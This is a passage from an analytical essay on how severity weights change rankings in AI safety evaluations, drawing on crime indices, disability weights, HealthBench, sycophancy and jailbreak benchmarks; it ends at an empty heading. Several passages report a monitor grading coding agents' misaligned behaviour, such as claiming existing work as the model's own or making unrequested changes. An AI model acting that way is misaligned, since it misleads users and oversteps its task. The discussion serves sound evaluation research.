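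### Ten must mean ten times as bad as one

Calculating expected harm involves adding and multiplying severity weights, so the weights have to be on a ratio scale. Numbers that only rank failures by severity aren't enough. Suppose the evaluator rates severity from 1 to 10 and gives the four categories 1, 1, 2 and 10. Per 10,000 conversations, A's harm is 1,622 and B's is 2,255. If the evaluator relabels the same scale to run from 0 to 9, the ratings become 0, 0, 1 and 9, and the totals become 223 for A and 131.5 for B. The ranking of A and B reverses, although the order of the categories and the gaps between them are the same. This doesn't contradict Elkan's result about adding a constant, because here only the weights for failures have changed and a good reply still has a weight of 0.

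A scale with a fixed top also limits how large the ratios can be. An evaluator may give delusional beliefs a 10 because that is the highest rating available, even if the harm is hundreds of times greater. With a top rating of 10, B could never win this comparison, because the threshold is 327.

### Severity within a category

An evaluator who uses a single h_c per category assumes that different models' failures in that category are about equally bad on average. Suppose endorsing a delusion does 10 units of harm in a mild case and 3,000 in a severe one. If 5% of A's failures and 30% of B's are severe, the average harm per failure is about 160 for A and 907 for B. Total harm is then about 2,070 for A and 3,152 for B. But if the evaluator pools both models' failures on the test, the average is about 346, which is above the threshold, so B looks slightly better. The ranking is wrong because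 the single weight overstates the harm of A's failures and understates the harm of B's.

Elkan describes costs that vary in this way within one type of mistake. In one example, refusing a fraudulent card payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but refuse a $100 payment only if the chance is above 15.5%. Using a single cost for "approving fraud" would lead to bad decisions on both large and small payments.

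The evaluator can deal with this by splitting the category or grading each failure. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for safety training, labels the type of harm and its severity separately. Of the unsafe pairs, 13.5% were minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe. The severity levels depend on how many people the harm affects and what kind of response it requires. They have no numerical weights, so an evaluator would still have to decide how many minor failures equal a severe one.

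When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on internal coding tasks, an automated monitor gave each case of misaligned behaviour a severity level, up to a maximum of 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was low severity. The rate of level 3 misbehaviour was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. A single severity weight per category would have counted GPT-5.5's extra minor failures as heavily as serious ones.

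Grading each failure requires a grader that recognises severe cases. Ji and colleagues trained a model to predict their labels, and it was right about 85% of the time overall but found only 64% of the severe pairs. OpenAI's monitor did better on clear cases. In repeated runs, it placed 21 real transcripts labelled level 3 at level 3 or above 97.6% of the time, but it did so only 69% of the time for 63 borderline transcripts. If severe failures have weights in the hundreds, missing a third of them causes a much larger error than mislabelling many minor ones.

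### Weights from outside, before the results

An evaluator who has seen the table above can put B ahead by choosing any h over 327, or A ahead by choosing a lower one. Even an honest evaluator can find one number more plausible after learning which model it favours. As with the taxonomy, the remedy is to fix the weights before running the models. If the weights come from a source outside the evaluation, critics can also examine that source and not only the evaluator's opinion.

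Weights from an outside source may still measure something other than harm. Four existing sets of severity weights show the alternatives. Freitag and colleagues' weights are for translation errors. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) weights crimes. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) estimates "disability weights" for the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares how much health people lose to different conditions. The fourth set comes from HealthBench, which tests how well language models handle conversations about health.

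| What the weights apply to | Where the numbers come from | Largest ratio between two weights | How frequency enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation errors | Statistical tests of system rankings | 250 | Number of errors in the test documents |
| Crimes | Sentencing guidelines | 5,475 | Number of reported offences |
| Diseases and injuries | Surveys of the public | About 250 | Number of people with the condition |
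| Health conversations | Physicians' judgement | 10 | It doesn't, as every conversation counts equally |

(The ratios leave out zero weights and, for HealthBench, ignore the sign of the points.)

### Weights chosen for stable rankings

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment of a translation and grade each one. An actual mistake was "major" and counted 5, a smaller imperfection was "minor" and counted 1, and a minor punctuation error counted 0.1. A segment too garbled to mark up counted 25. To choose the weight for major errors, they fixed minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart.

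This is a sensible way to design a precise test, but it isn't evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. They also dropped the "critical" level that many versions of the scheme include, because its definition often depends on context and they expected it to be highly subjective. A mistranslated dose in a medicine leaflet would therefore count the same as any other major error.

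In Freitag and colleagues' data, the exact weight hardly matters. Doubling the published contribution of major errors (which also doubles the weight of garbled segments) leaves the ten English-to-German translations in the same order, except that two systems tie. Translations with more major errors generally had more minor ones too, so almost any weights would give a similar ranking. Models A and B differ in opposite directions across categories, so their weights need to be chosen more carefully. Published weights can also become a convention. *HiMATE* (2025), a system that uses language models to evaluate translations, uses weights close to those of Freitag and colleagues.

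### Weights from sentencing guidelines

The Cambridge index multiplies the number of offences of each type by a sentence in days, which is the lowest starting point in the English and Welsh guidelines for an offender with no previous convictions. Homicide counts for 5,475 days (15 years), rape for 1,825, robbery for 365 and shoplifting for 2. Where the starting point is a fine, Sherman and colleagues use the time needed to earn it at the minimum wage.

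Weighting crimes by severity gives very different results from simply counting them. In 2011/12 there were about 560 shop thefts for every homicide, but homicide contributed almost five times as much to the index. Over the nine years from 2002/03, the number of crimes fell by 37% and the index by only 21%, partly because recorded rapes rose by 24%.

Sherman and colleagues argue that a usable index must reflect a democratic process, give consistent results and cost almost nothing. They reject maximum sentences as weights because courts rarely impose them and rare cases determine them. They also reject the sentences that courts actually impose, which depend on the offender as well as the offence and shift with media attention. The democratic requirement is partly practical, since police officers in several countries told the researchers they couldn't use such an index openly until the government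 approved it.

They also exclude offences that police or store detectives discover through their own efforts, such as drug possession. Otherwise, making more arrests would look like an increase in crime. A pooled evaluation has the same fault, because writing more prompts in a category gives that category more weight.

One criticism is that criminal sentences reflect blame as well as harm. Ignoring the offender's record removes some of the effect of blame, but people who intend an injury generally face longer sentences than people who cause the same injury carelessly. Another is that heavy weights give the police a reason to misclassify serious offences. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that serious offences are few and therefore easy to audit. The weights can also change when the law does. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing warns in *What is the Cambridge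 Crime Harm Index?* that the weights for housing offences and hare coursing rest on preliminary guidelines.

The bigger difficulty is that respectable sources disagree about the size of the ratios. Sherman and colleagues mention a large American survey from the 1980s in which the public's severity ratings for crimes ran from 0.2 to 72.1, a ratio of about 360. Pennsylvania's official gravity scores run from 1 for a minor misdemeanour to 14 for murder. The Cambridge index has a ratio of 5,475 between homicide and common assault. All three put murder far above petty offences, but if a decision depended on whether the ratio was above 327, Pennsylvania's ratio would be too low, the survey's would be slightly above the threshold, and the Cambridge index's would be far above it.

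### Weights from surveys

The disability weights come closest to what expected harm requires. A weight of 0 means full health and a weight of 1 means a loss equivalent to death. Researchers calculate a condition's yearly burden by multiplying its weight by the number of people living with it, so severity and frequency are separate factors. The ratios between weights also have a definite meaning. At a weight of 0.05, living with a condition for 20 years is as great a loss as dying one year early.

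Salomon and colleagues surveyed about 30,000 people in two steps:

1. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. The more often respondents agree, the further apart the two conditions are likely to be, so a statistical model can estimate the distances between all 220 conditions from these choices.
2. Some respondents to the online survey also compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. Their answers link the distances to the scale from 0 to 1, since comparing two illnesses can't show how bad either is relative to death.

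Step 1 worked well, with each country's results correlating at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee similar ratios. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* also found that weights from 37,318 Japanese respondents correlated highly with the global weights, yet the two sets differed by more than a factor of two for 24.3% of the 226 comparable conditions. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town whose weights also differed significantly from the global ones, and questions whether any single set can apply everywhere.

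Step 2 is less secure. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* borrowed its link to the scale from the global study, in part because earlier research had found that the public's online answers to such questions were of low quality. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) found that the weights are also sensitive to details in the wording of the descriptions.

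The method can also change a weight substantially. Earlier global weights came largely from a small group of health professionals, whose choices *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* calls arbitrary. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 under the earlier approach to 0.01 in the 2012 results. This may be partly because the new survey asked about loss of health, not loss of wellbeing. An evaluator who surveyed people about sycophancy would face a similar choice, such as whether to ask about the risk of psychological injury or about everything that makes a person's life worse.

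These weaknesses are easier to see than those of the other schemes because the researchers publish an uncertainty interval for every weight. The weight for acute schizophrenia is 0.756 (interval 0.571 to 0.894), and the weight for mild anaemia is 0.005 (interval 0.002 to 0.011). Given the anaemia interval alone, the ratio between the two weights could vary more than fivefold.

### Weights from experts

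In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria for each conversation and assign each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring, in which a judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. A conversation's score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, and the overall score is the mean over conversations.

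Setting points for each conversation lets a physician take the particular case into account. Failing to recommend an ambulance can lose a model ten points in one conversation and none in another, which a category-level weight could not achieve. But the value of a point depends on how many are available. Ten points are half the score in a conversation with 20 available and a tenth in one with 100. The scoring also doesn't ensure that a −10 from one physician reflects the same harm as a −10 from another.

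HealthBench combines avoiding harm and being thorough in one score. OpenAI notes that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and it now adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment lowered GPT-5.1's score from 64.2 to 50.9 and GPT-5's from 63.1 to 57.7, putting GPT-5 ahead. This doesn't show which model's advice is more dangerous. Although experts chose the weights, a HealthBench score isn't an estimate of expected harm.

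### When harm depends on the user

One objection to severity weights is that the harm from a sycophantic reply depends on who receives it. One user may dismiss a reply that endorses a delusion, while another may stop taking medication because of it. The harm also depends on safeguards outside the model, which an external evaluator may know little about. The average harm in a category may therefore be unknowable.

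Harm may vary between users, but calculating expected harm requires only the average across those who have such conversations. Safeguards that stop the same share of failures in every category reduce both models' expected harm by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. Uneven safeguards do change the threshold. If a separate system caught 90% of endorsed delusions and no other failures, an endorsed delusion would have to be about 3,265 times as bad as an endorsed false claim for B to be the less harmful model.

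The average harm per failure is still hard to estimate when a few users suffer nearly all the harm. Incident reports provide some evidence about serious cases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents from a public database on 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. But people report incidents voluntarily, and the ratings don't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events. The reports also leave out the far more numerous failures nobody thought worth reporting, so we can't calculate the average from them.

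A better reply to the objection is that the evaluator often needs only bounds, not the average itself. A causes less harm than B if h is below 327, so a defensible range of 10 to 100 favours A and a range of 500 to 5,000 favours B. The ranking is uncertain only if the range includes 327.

Disability weights can express the threshold as lost healthy life, which people can discuss. Suppose that one endorsed delusion in 10,000 causes an acute psychotic episode lasting three months. With the weight for acute schizophrenia, the loss from that episode is 0.756 × 0.25, or about 0.19 years of healthy life, which averages about ten minutes per endorsed delusion. A would then be the less harmful model if users lost the equivalent of at least two seconds of healthy life, on average, each time a model agreed with a false claim. If one endorsed delusion in 100 caused such an episode, that threshold would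 be about three minutes. These calculations ignore deaths and harm to other people, so the true figures could be higher. The comparison depends mainly on how often an endorsement causes an episode that would not have happened otherwise, which the evaluation can't measure.

The other inputs also need ranges. If siding with the user in a dispute is 5 times as bad as agreeing with a false claim, instead of twice as bad, the threshold for delusions falls from 327 to 216. If it is 11 times as bad, B causes less harm even if endorsing delusions causes none. The threshold also depends on traffic data. It would fall by about half if delusional conversations were 0.2% of relevant use instead of 0.1%.

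Sampling error adds further uncertainty because the delusion rates come from only 50 conversations. If the two models' responses are independent, the 20-point gap between their rates has a 95% interval of about 5 to 35 points. With everything else fixed, the threshold could then be anywhere from about 190 to 1,400. A value of h below 100 would still favour A across that range, but a value of about 400 would not favour either model.

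## What goes wrong when evaluators choose severity weights

An evaluator with good reason to weight categories by severity still has to choose the weights, and often starts from labels such as mild, moderate and severe. Converting these labels to 1, 2 and 3 and averaging them causes the same problem as averaging the 1 to 10 ratings discussed earlier, because the labels only rank severity.

### Labels used as quantities

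Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, measures how models respond to users who are drifting into delusion. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes the scoring. The test runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns, in which another model plays an open-minded and easily influenced user. GPT-5 grades every turn, rating the intensity of each behaviour from 1 to 3. Protective behaviour, such as contradicting harmful statements or recommending professional help, raises the tested model's score, while flattery, escalation, affirming delusions and dangerous advice lower it. A weighted average of the ratings gives a safety score from 0 to 100. In the first results, GPT-5 itself scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

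Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), including Paech, adapted the test in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* to compare two versions of ChatGPT. Their main measure adds up the intensities of all instances of a behaviour and divides the total by the number of turns. By this measure, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5 in ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface. This comparison assumes that the ratings are quantities. GPT-5's mean for escalation was 0.28, or 5.6 points over a 20-turn conversation, which could come from five or six mild escalations or two severe ones.

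An invented example shows how much the coding can matter. Suppose models C and D produce these failures per 100 turns.

| Intensity | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 10 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 |
| Severe | 0 | 4 |
| **Total with 1, 2 and 3 points** | **50** | **32** |
| **Total with 1, 10 and 100 points** | **90** | **460** |

Both codings keep the labels in the same order, but D's total is 36% lower than C's with the first coding and five times as high with the second. D is worse if a severe failure is more than 7.5 times as bad as a mild one, because D's four severe failures then outweigh C's 30 extra mild ones. Evaluators can't tell from the labels whether the true ratio is above or below 7.5.

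If one model has fewer severe failures, fewer failures that are at least moderate, and fewer failures overall than another, it does better under every coding that keeps the severity levels in order. C and D don't meet this condition, because C has more failures in total (45 against 19) but D has more at the two higher levels.

Checking the ratings against human judgement doesn't usually establish the spacing between them either. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) converted ELEPHANT's yes-or-no labels into scores from 1 to 5. The higher the score, the larger the share of responses that most human annotators had called sycophantic. This is good evidence that the scores are in the right order. But a response that everyone recognises as flattery may do less harm than one that divides the annotators, so the difference in harm between a 4 and a 5 remains unknown.

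Computer security has had the same argument about the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst picks labels for each flaw, and a formula turns them into a score. In version 3.1, the formula uses 0.22 for a "low" loss of confidentiality and 0.56 for a "high" one. In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) objected that the system's designers had not justified this formula, and that ordered labels don't support such arithmetic.

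One remedy is to count only the failures at or above a cutoff. When Anthropic compared 16 models on delusional sycophancy and three other behaviours, it reported the share of test runs that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The grader then only has to separate runs that deserve a 7 or higher from the rest. The drawbacks are that a 7 counts as much as a 10 and that the evaluator has to choose the cutoff.

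That choice can matter a great deal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied how researchers score attempts to make models produce harmful output. When one judge rated attempts from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted as success. The cutoff mattered far less for a judge that rated from 0 to 10. Its success rates stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because it gave mostly zeros and tens.

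### Choices that can favour a model

An evaluator who has seen the results can often find a plausible argument for weights that favour either model. With severity weights of 1, 1, 2 and 10 for the four invented categories, and no adjustment for traffic, model B leads A by 15.4 points. With weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, A leads by 2.7 points. The first set reflects how badly a delusion can end, and the second reflects how many people encounter false claims and empty praise.

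Such choices can also be hard to notice because they don't look like weights. In Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, nine models answered adversarial prompts on seven topics, from violence to bias and censorship. For each topic, the Risk Severity Index starts at 0.5, rises with the share of harmful responses (D) and falls with the share of refusals (R). The published scores fit

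RSI = 0.5 + 0.5 × D − 0.5 × R

(The text gives an increment of 0.05 per percentage point, which is ten times too large. With no refusals, a model that responded harmfully 11% of the time would already exceed the index's maximum of 1.)

Some responses are neither harmful nor refusals. If their share is N, then R = 1 − D − N, and the formula becomes

RSI = D + 0.5 × N

So the index counts a harmless answer as half as bad as a harmful one. On violence, this changes which model comes first.

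| Model | Harmful | Neither harmful nor a refusal | Refusals | RSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 0% | 55% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.475 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0.525 |

Claude gave the fewest harmful responses but has the worst index of the three. It would have the best if a harmless answer counted less than a fifth as much as a harmful one. (The gap is small in any case. All the rates for this topic are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 prompts, so one response separates Claude's harmful share from the others'.)

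Penalizing a model for answering is somewhat justified when the prompt asks for help with an attack, since a harmless reply may have come close to being harmful. It makes less sense for bias and censorship. On those prompts, Mistral 7B gave harmful responses 10% of the time and GPT-4o 30%, yet both scored 0.55. Claude gave no harmful responses and still scored 0.40, which counts as "minor" harm on the index.

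Despite its name, the index doesn't weight topics by how serious they are. It labels DeepSeek V3's online version "severe" on bias and censorship, with a score of 0.85, but Claude only "moderate" on violence, with a score of 0.525. These labels mostly describe how often a model fails.

Evaluators also choose the prompts. Akiri and colleagues refined theirs against DeepSeek V3, whose online version then had the highest or joint-highest index on six of the seven topics. They acknowledge that this put the model at a disadvantage and advise readers to use the index only to compare models, but prompts refined against one model distort those comparisons. There is no evidence that Akiri and colleagues meant to favour anyone, but an evaluator who did could make the same choices without attracting attention.

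The evaluator can also change which model looks safer by choosing a different judge. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges from published papers to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier labelled 4.4% of Llama 2's responses and 1.9% of Llama 3's as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool labelled 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found almost no difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but a paper that used only one judge might not have made that correction.

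### What expert panels can settle

A natural response is to take the decision away from the evaluator. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *SceneJailEval*, used ten experts to set weights for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test covers 14 scenarios, such as violent crime and privacy invasion. It scores a harmful response from 0 to 5 on up to four dimensions: how accurate it is, how specific, how severe the consequences could be and how many people they could affect. The experts chose and weighted the dimensions separately for each scenario, in two stages:

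1. In the Delphi method, experts rank the dimensions anonymously, see a summary of the group's rankings, and revise their own. The rounds end when the rankings are close enough, for example when their standard deviation is below a quarter of their mean.
2. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts say how much more important one dimension is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. A matrix holds all the pairwise ratios, and its principal eigenvector gives the weights. A consistency ratio below 0.1 means that the comparisons fit together acceptably.

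Anonymity makes it harder for a senior expert to dominate, and the second stage produces ratios instead of a ranking. The procedure also leaves a record that critics can inspect.

The consistency check is lenient, however. If an expert says that severity is twice as important as specificity, and specificity twice as important as reach, then severity should be four times as important as reach. An expert who says nine times instead still gets a consistency ratio of only about 0.06. Even perfectly consistent experts could all be wrong about the ratios, and they cannot give a ratio above 9, the scale's maximum.

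More importantly, the experts weighted dimensions within each scenario but didn't weight the scenarios against each other. The severity scale also changes between scenarios. The top rating means death or mass casualties for violent crime, extreme vulgarity for sexual content, and a breach of core political or cultural taboos for "regional sensitive issues". Jiang and colleagues then average the harm scores across all scenarios, as if a 5 meant the same in each.

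GPT-4o's results show this effect. Its average harm score was 2.76 on regional issues, where 70.37% of attacks succeeded, and 0.07 on child sexual exploitation, where 10.71% did. Unsuccessful attacks count as zero, so the average successful attack scored about 3.9 on regional issues and 0.7 on child sexual exploitation. Perhaps the exploitation responses contained little usable detail, but the two averages come from different scales, so we can't tell which failures were worse by comparing them.

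Five security experts also rated the responses, and their scores correlated at 0.94 with the automated ones. Because the experts used the same scenario-specific criteria as the automated judge, the correlation shows that the judge follows the criteria but doesn't establish that the criteria measure harm correctly.

### Noise in the heaviest category

The gravest categories often have the fewest items, so severity weights tend to give the least precise rates the most influence. In the invented evaluation, model A's macro average has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. With category weights of 1, 1, 2 and 10, the standard error is

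√[(1² × 0.00015 + 1² × 0.00064 + 2² × 0.0024 + 10² × 0.0042) / 14²] = 0.047

or 4.7 points. The 50 delusional conversations account for 98% of the variance. One more endorsed delusion raises A's score by 1.4 points, 120 times as much as one more endorsed false claim.

Severity weights can make a comparison clearer even when they add noise. B's lead grows from 5.25 points under the macro average to 15.4 under the severity weights, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 26.4. The lead grows because the two models differ most in the most heavily weighted category. If B had endorsed 12 of the 50 delusions instead of five, its weighted lead would be 5.4 points, with an interval from −7.1 to 18.0.

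Evaluators can fix this by collecting more items in the heavily weighted categories. Using about 260 delusional conversations instead of 50 would bring A's standard error back to 2.1 points. With a fixed total of 1,000 items, the most precise design would use about 730 for delusions and cut the standard error to 1.4 points, but it would leave only about 50 for false claims, making that category's own rate much less reliable.

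Adding more items doesn't correct a judge's systematic errors, and the weights magnify them. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of good replies. In the false claims category, this would raise B's rate from 20% to 24% and its score by 0.3 points. In the delusions category, it would raise the rate from 10% to 14.5% and the score by 3.2 points.

Real judges make such errors, sometimes especially on the gravest subjects. In Wan and colleagues' study, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator did not count as harmful. A search for refusal phrases identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool processed only the response, so it could flag a refusal that mentioned a bomb. A severity weight on weapons would have increased the penalty for refusing those requests.

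In OpenAI's stress tests, 86.8% of GPT-5.5's responses in the hate category were acceptable, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that requests to translate text with disallowed content had caused the low score, and that fulfilling them didn't break its rules. With nine equally weighted categories, this 7.5-point drop lowers the average by 0.8 points. If hate counted ten times as much as each other category, it would lower the average by 4.2 points.

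Judges can also underrate severe failures, especially unfamiliar ones. OpenAI tested this by removing a category's description from the instructions of the monitor that grades its coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor would have put 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. If level 3 counted ten times as much as level 2, the weighted score could miss most of the harm when models misbehave in a new way.

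### Severity counted twice

Category weights work as intended only if the response scores don't already reflect how serious the category is. Suppose an evaluator considers an endorsed delusion ten times as bad as an endorsed false claim and weights the categories accordingly. If the judge rates each response for harm from 0 to 5, it may give a typical endorsed delusion a 5 and a typical endorsed false claim a 1. After weighting, the delusion counts 50 times as much as the false claim.

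Severity can also affect how evaluators define a failure. Wan and colleagues' annotation rules are stricter for some requests than others. A response that gives instructions for weapons or hacking counts as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. This extra caution about dangerous requests is defensible, but it raises the measured failure rate for weapons relative to fake news. Giving weapons a higher severity weight would then increase their influence on the average score a second time.

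Overlapping dimensions have a similar effect. In SceneJailEval, "mass casualties" earns the top rating for severity in violent crime, and national impact earns the top rating for reach, so a response that could help kill many people gains points on both. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one sentence could count as sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of a delusion. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that using fewer, non-overlapping behaviours would also help graders agree. When their two human graders scored individual behaviours in each turn, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.41, although the main findings held with either grader.

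Evaluators can check whether they are counting severity twice by comparing the average unweighted score of failures in each category. If failures in the heavier categories already score higher, the scores probably reflect severity. The evaluator can then ask the judge to score only how fully the response shows the behaviour, and use the category weights to account for severity. Or the evaluator can drop the category weights and have the judge rate harm on a single scale for all categories.

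### Good results that offset grave ones

Every weighted average allows *compensation*, in which good results in one category offset bad results in another. Severity weights limit this but don't prevent it. Under the macro average, a model with perfect results on false claims, weak work and disputes could endorse 79% of delusional beliefs and match B's score of 19.75%. With weights of 1, 1, 2 and 10, it could endorse 19.4% and match B's weighted score, although that is still almost twice B's rate of endorsement.

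In SceneJailEval, Claude 3.5 looks by far the safest of five models, because only 1.91% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 15.06% for GPT-4o. But on child sexual exploitation, 10.71% of attacks succeeded against both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, and none succeeded against the other three models. The figure is consistent with 3 successes in 28 attempts, which gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 27%, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude fails. It is still a reason to investigate, and a reader who saw only the overall average would miss it.

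Compensation can also occur between frequency and severity. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* ranks AI agents in an airline task by a safety score with two parts, called compliance and harm. The published figures closely fit

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

If the first bracket is how often an agent breaks a rule and the second is how serious its violations are, this is a form of expected harm. The agent in third place has the worst harm score of all 11 agents, at 0.21, but its compliance of 0.95 lifts its safety score to 0.96. The leader has a harm score of 0.46 and a safety score of 0.97. Rare, serious violations therefore score almost the same as more frequent, milder ones, although the difference is very important to a company that can absorb many small losses but not a large one.

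An average over turns can also hide differences in timing. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help at similar rates in the chat interface. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A user whose delusion is deepening needs the referral later in the conversation, so the two models may not protect that user equally well despite their similar averages.

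### Reporting the distribution or setting limits

An evaluator can report the number of failures at each severity level instead of a weighted average. OpenAI did this in the test of GPT-5.5 on internal coding tasks described earlier. It also grouped the flagged cases by what the user wanted and what the model did wrong, which gives developers specific behaviours to fix and so is easier to act on than a score. OpenAI traced much of the difference from the previous model to a few such behaviours, including acting as if existing work were the model's own and making changes when the user had only asked a question.

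A distribution avoids assumptions about how many mild failures equal a severe one, but it may not rank the models, as with C and D above. Estimating failure rates at the highest severity levels also requires very large samples. If an evaluator sees no failures in 10,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the usual 95% upper bound).

If a category has a pass-or-fail limit, good scores elsewhere can't make up for a bad score in that category. For example, a clinic might reject any chatbot that endorses more than 2% of delusional beliefs. But 50 conversations are too few to enforce this rule, because a model that passes all 50 could still have a true rate of 5.8%. A model would have to pass 149 out of 149 conversations to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 2%. The limit also separates a model at 2.1% from one at 1.9% but not from one at 30%. Both A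 and B would fail, which may be the right answer for a clinic but doesn't help a developer decide which to improve.

Another option is to report only the worst category. OpenAI uses a related measure for jailbreaks, reporting models' worst-case success in resisting attacks. With category rates, though, the worst category often ranks worst just because of noise. If a model has a true rate of 10% in each of ten categories and the evaluator tests 50 items in each, the highest observed rate will be about 16% or 17% on average. The category with the highest rate also isn't necessarily the gravest. For both A and B, the highest rate is for siding with the user in disputes, so the worst-category score ignores delusions.

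### Measuring the tail

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, borrow a measure of risk from finance. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three judge models rate each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, on scales from 0 to 1. If h_i is the rating on dimension i, the response's risk is

L = Σ −log(1 − h_i + 0.000001)

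The small constant keeps the logarithm finite when a rating is 1. A model's main score is the average of L over its worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts, so good behaviour on the other 95% can't offset these failures. Abhishek and colleagues propose rejecting any model whose tail score exceeds a chosen limit, and grouping models into tiers when the differences between them are too small to measure.

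| Model | Mean risk | Mean risk over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages obscure differences in the tail, but their results support this less strongly than they suggest. Of the 11 models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap ranks when models are ranked by tail score instead of mean, and their tail scores differ by just 8%. The highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail score is only five times the lowest. On these prompts, models with bad averages also had bad tail scores. A tail measure would be more useful for models like A and B, where having more mild failures doesn't mean having more grave ones.

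The tail measure also uses severity weights, because its logarithm turns a rating of 0.5 into 0.69 and a rating of 1 into 13.8, so the top rating counts 20 times as much as the middle one. With a constant of 0.001 instead of 0.000001, the top rating would count 10 times as much. Abhishek and colleagues say that their risk scores are meaningful as an ordering, but averaging the worst 5% still treats the scores as quantities.

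The tail score also depends on the mix of prompts. Adding 901 easy prompts would increase the worst 5% from about 45 prompts to about 90, and the tail score would probably fall even though the model hadn't changed. A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models under test. The evaluation hid which model had written each response, but the judges could still give better scores to responses in their own style.

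### How clinical trials combine outcomes

Medical researchers have a similar problem with composite endpoints, which combine events such as death, heart attack and admission to hospital into one outcome. Many trials record the outcome when a patient has the first of these events. A drug can then appear to prevent "death or hospital admission" when it only reduces admissions.

Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues (2005), in *Validity of Composite End Points in Clinical Trials*, suggest that readers ask three questions: whether the components are similarly important to patients, whether the more and less important ones occur about equally often, and whether the treatment probably has similar effects on each. If the answers are mostly no, readers should look at the components separately. For the invented sycophancy evaluation, all three answers are no. A delusion is more serious than a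 false claim and comes up 700 times less often, and A does better on one while B does better on the other.

The *win ratio* of Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012) uses only the order of severity of the outcomes. Researchers compare a treated patient with an untreated one, first on the most severe outcome, such as death. They move to the next outcome only if the first doesn't decide the comparison. The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better, divided by the number in which the untreated patient did better.

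An evaluator could adapt this to models by imagining a user who has one conversation of each kind. The comparison starts with delusions, then moves to disputes, weak work and false claims. If all the failures are independent, B wins 54% of comparisons, A wins 28% and the rest are ties, which gives B a win ratio of 1.9. Each model wins 41% if the order of severity is reversed.

This solves the problem with labels, since the evaluator never has to decide whether a severe failure is worth three mild ones or a hundred. But a win on a delusion counts no more than a win on a false claim. When severe failures are rare, most pairs tie on them, and the milder categories determine the result. Like harm per exposure, the ratio doesn't account for how often each kind of conversation comes up in real use.

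### Equal weights are also a severity judgement

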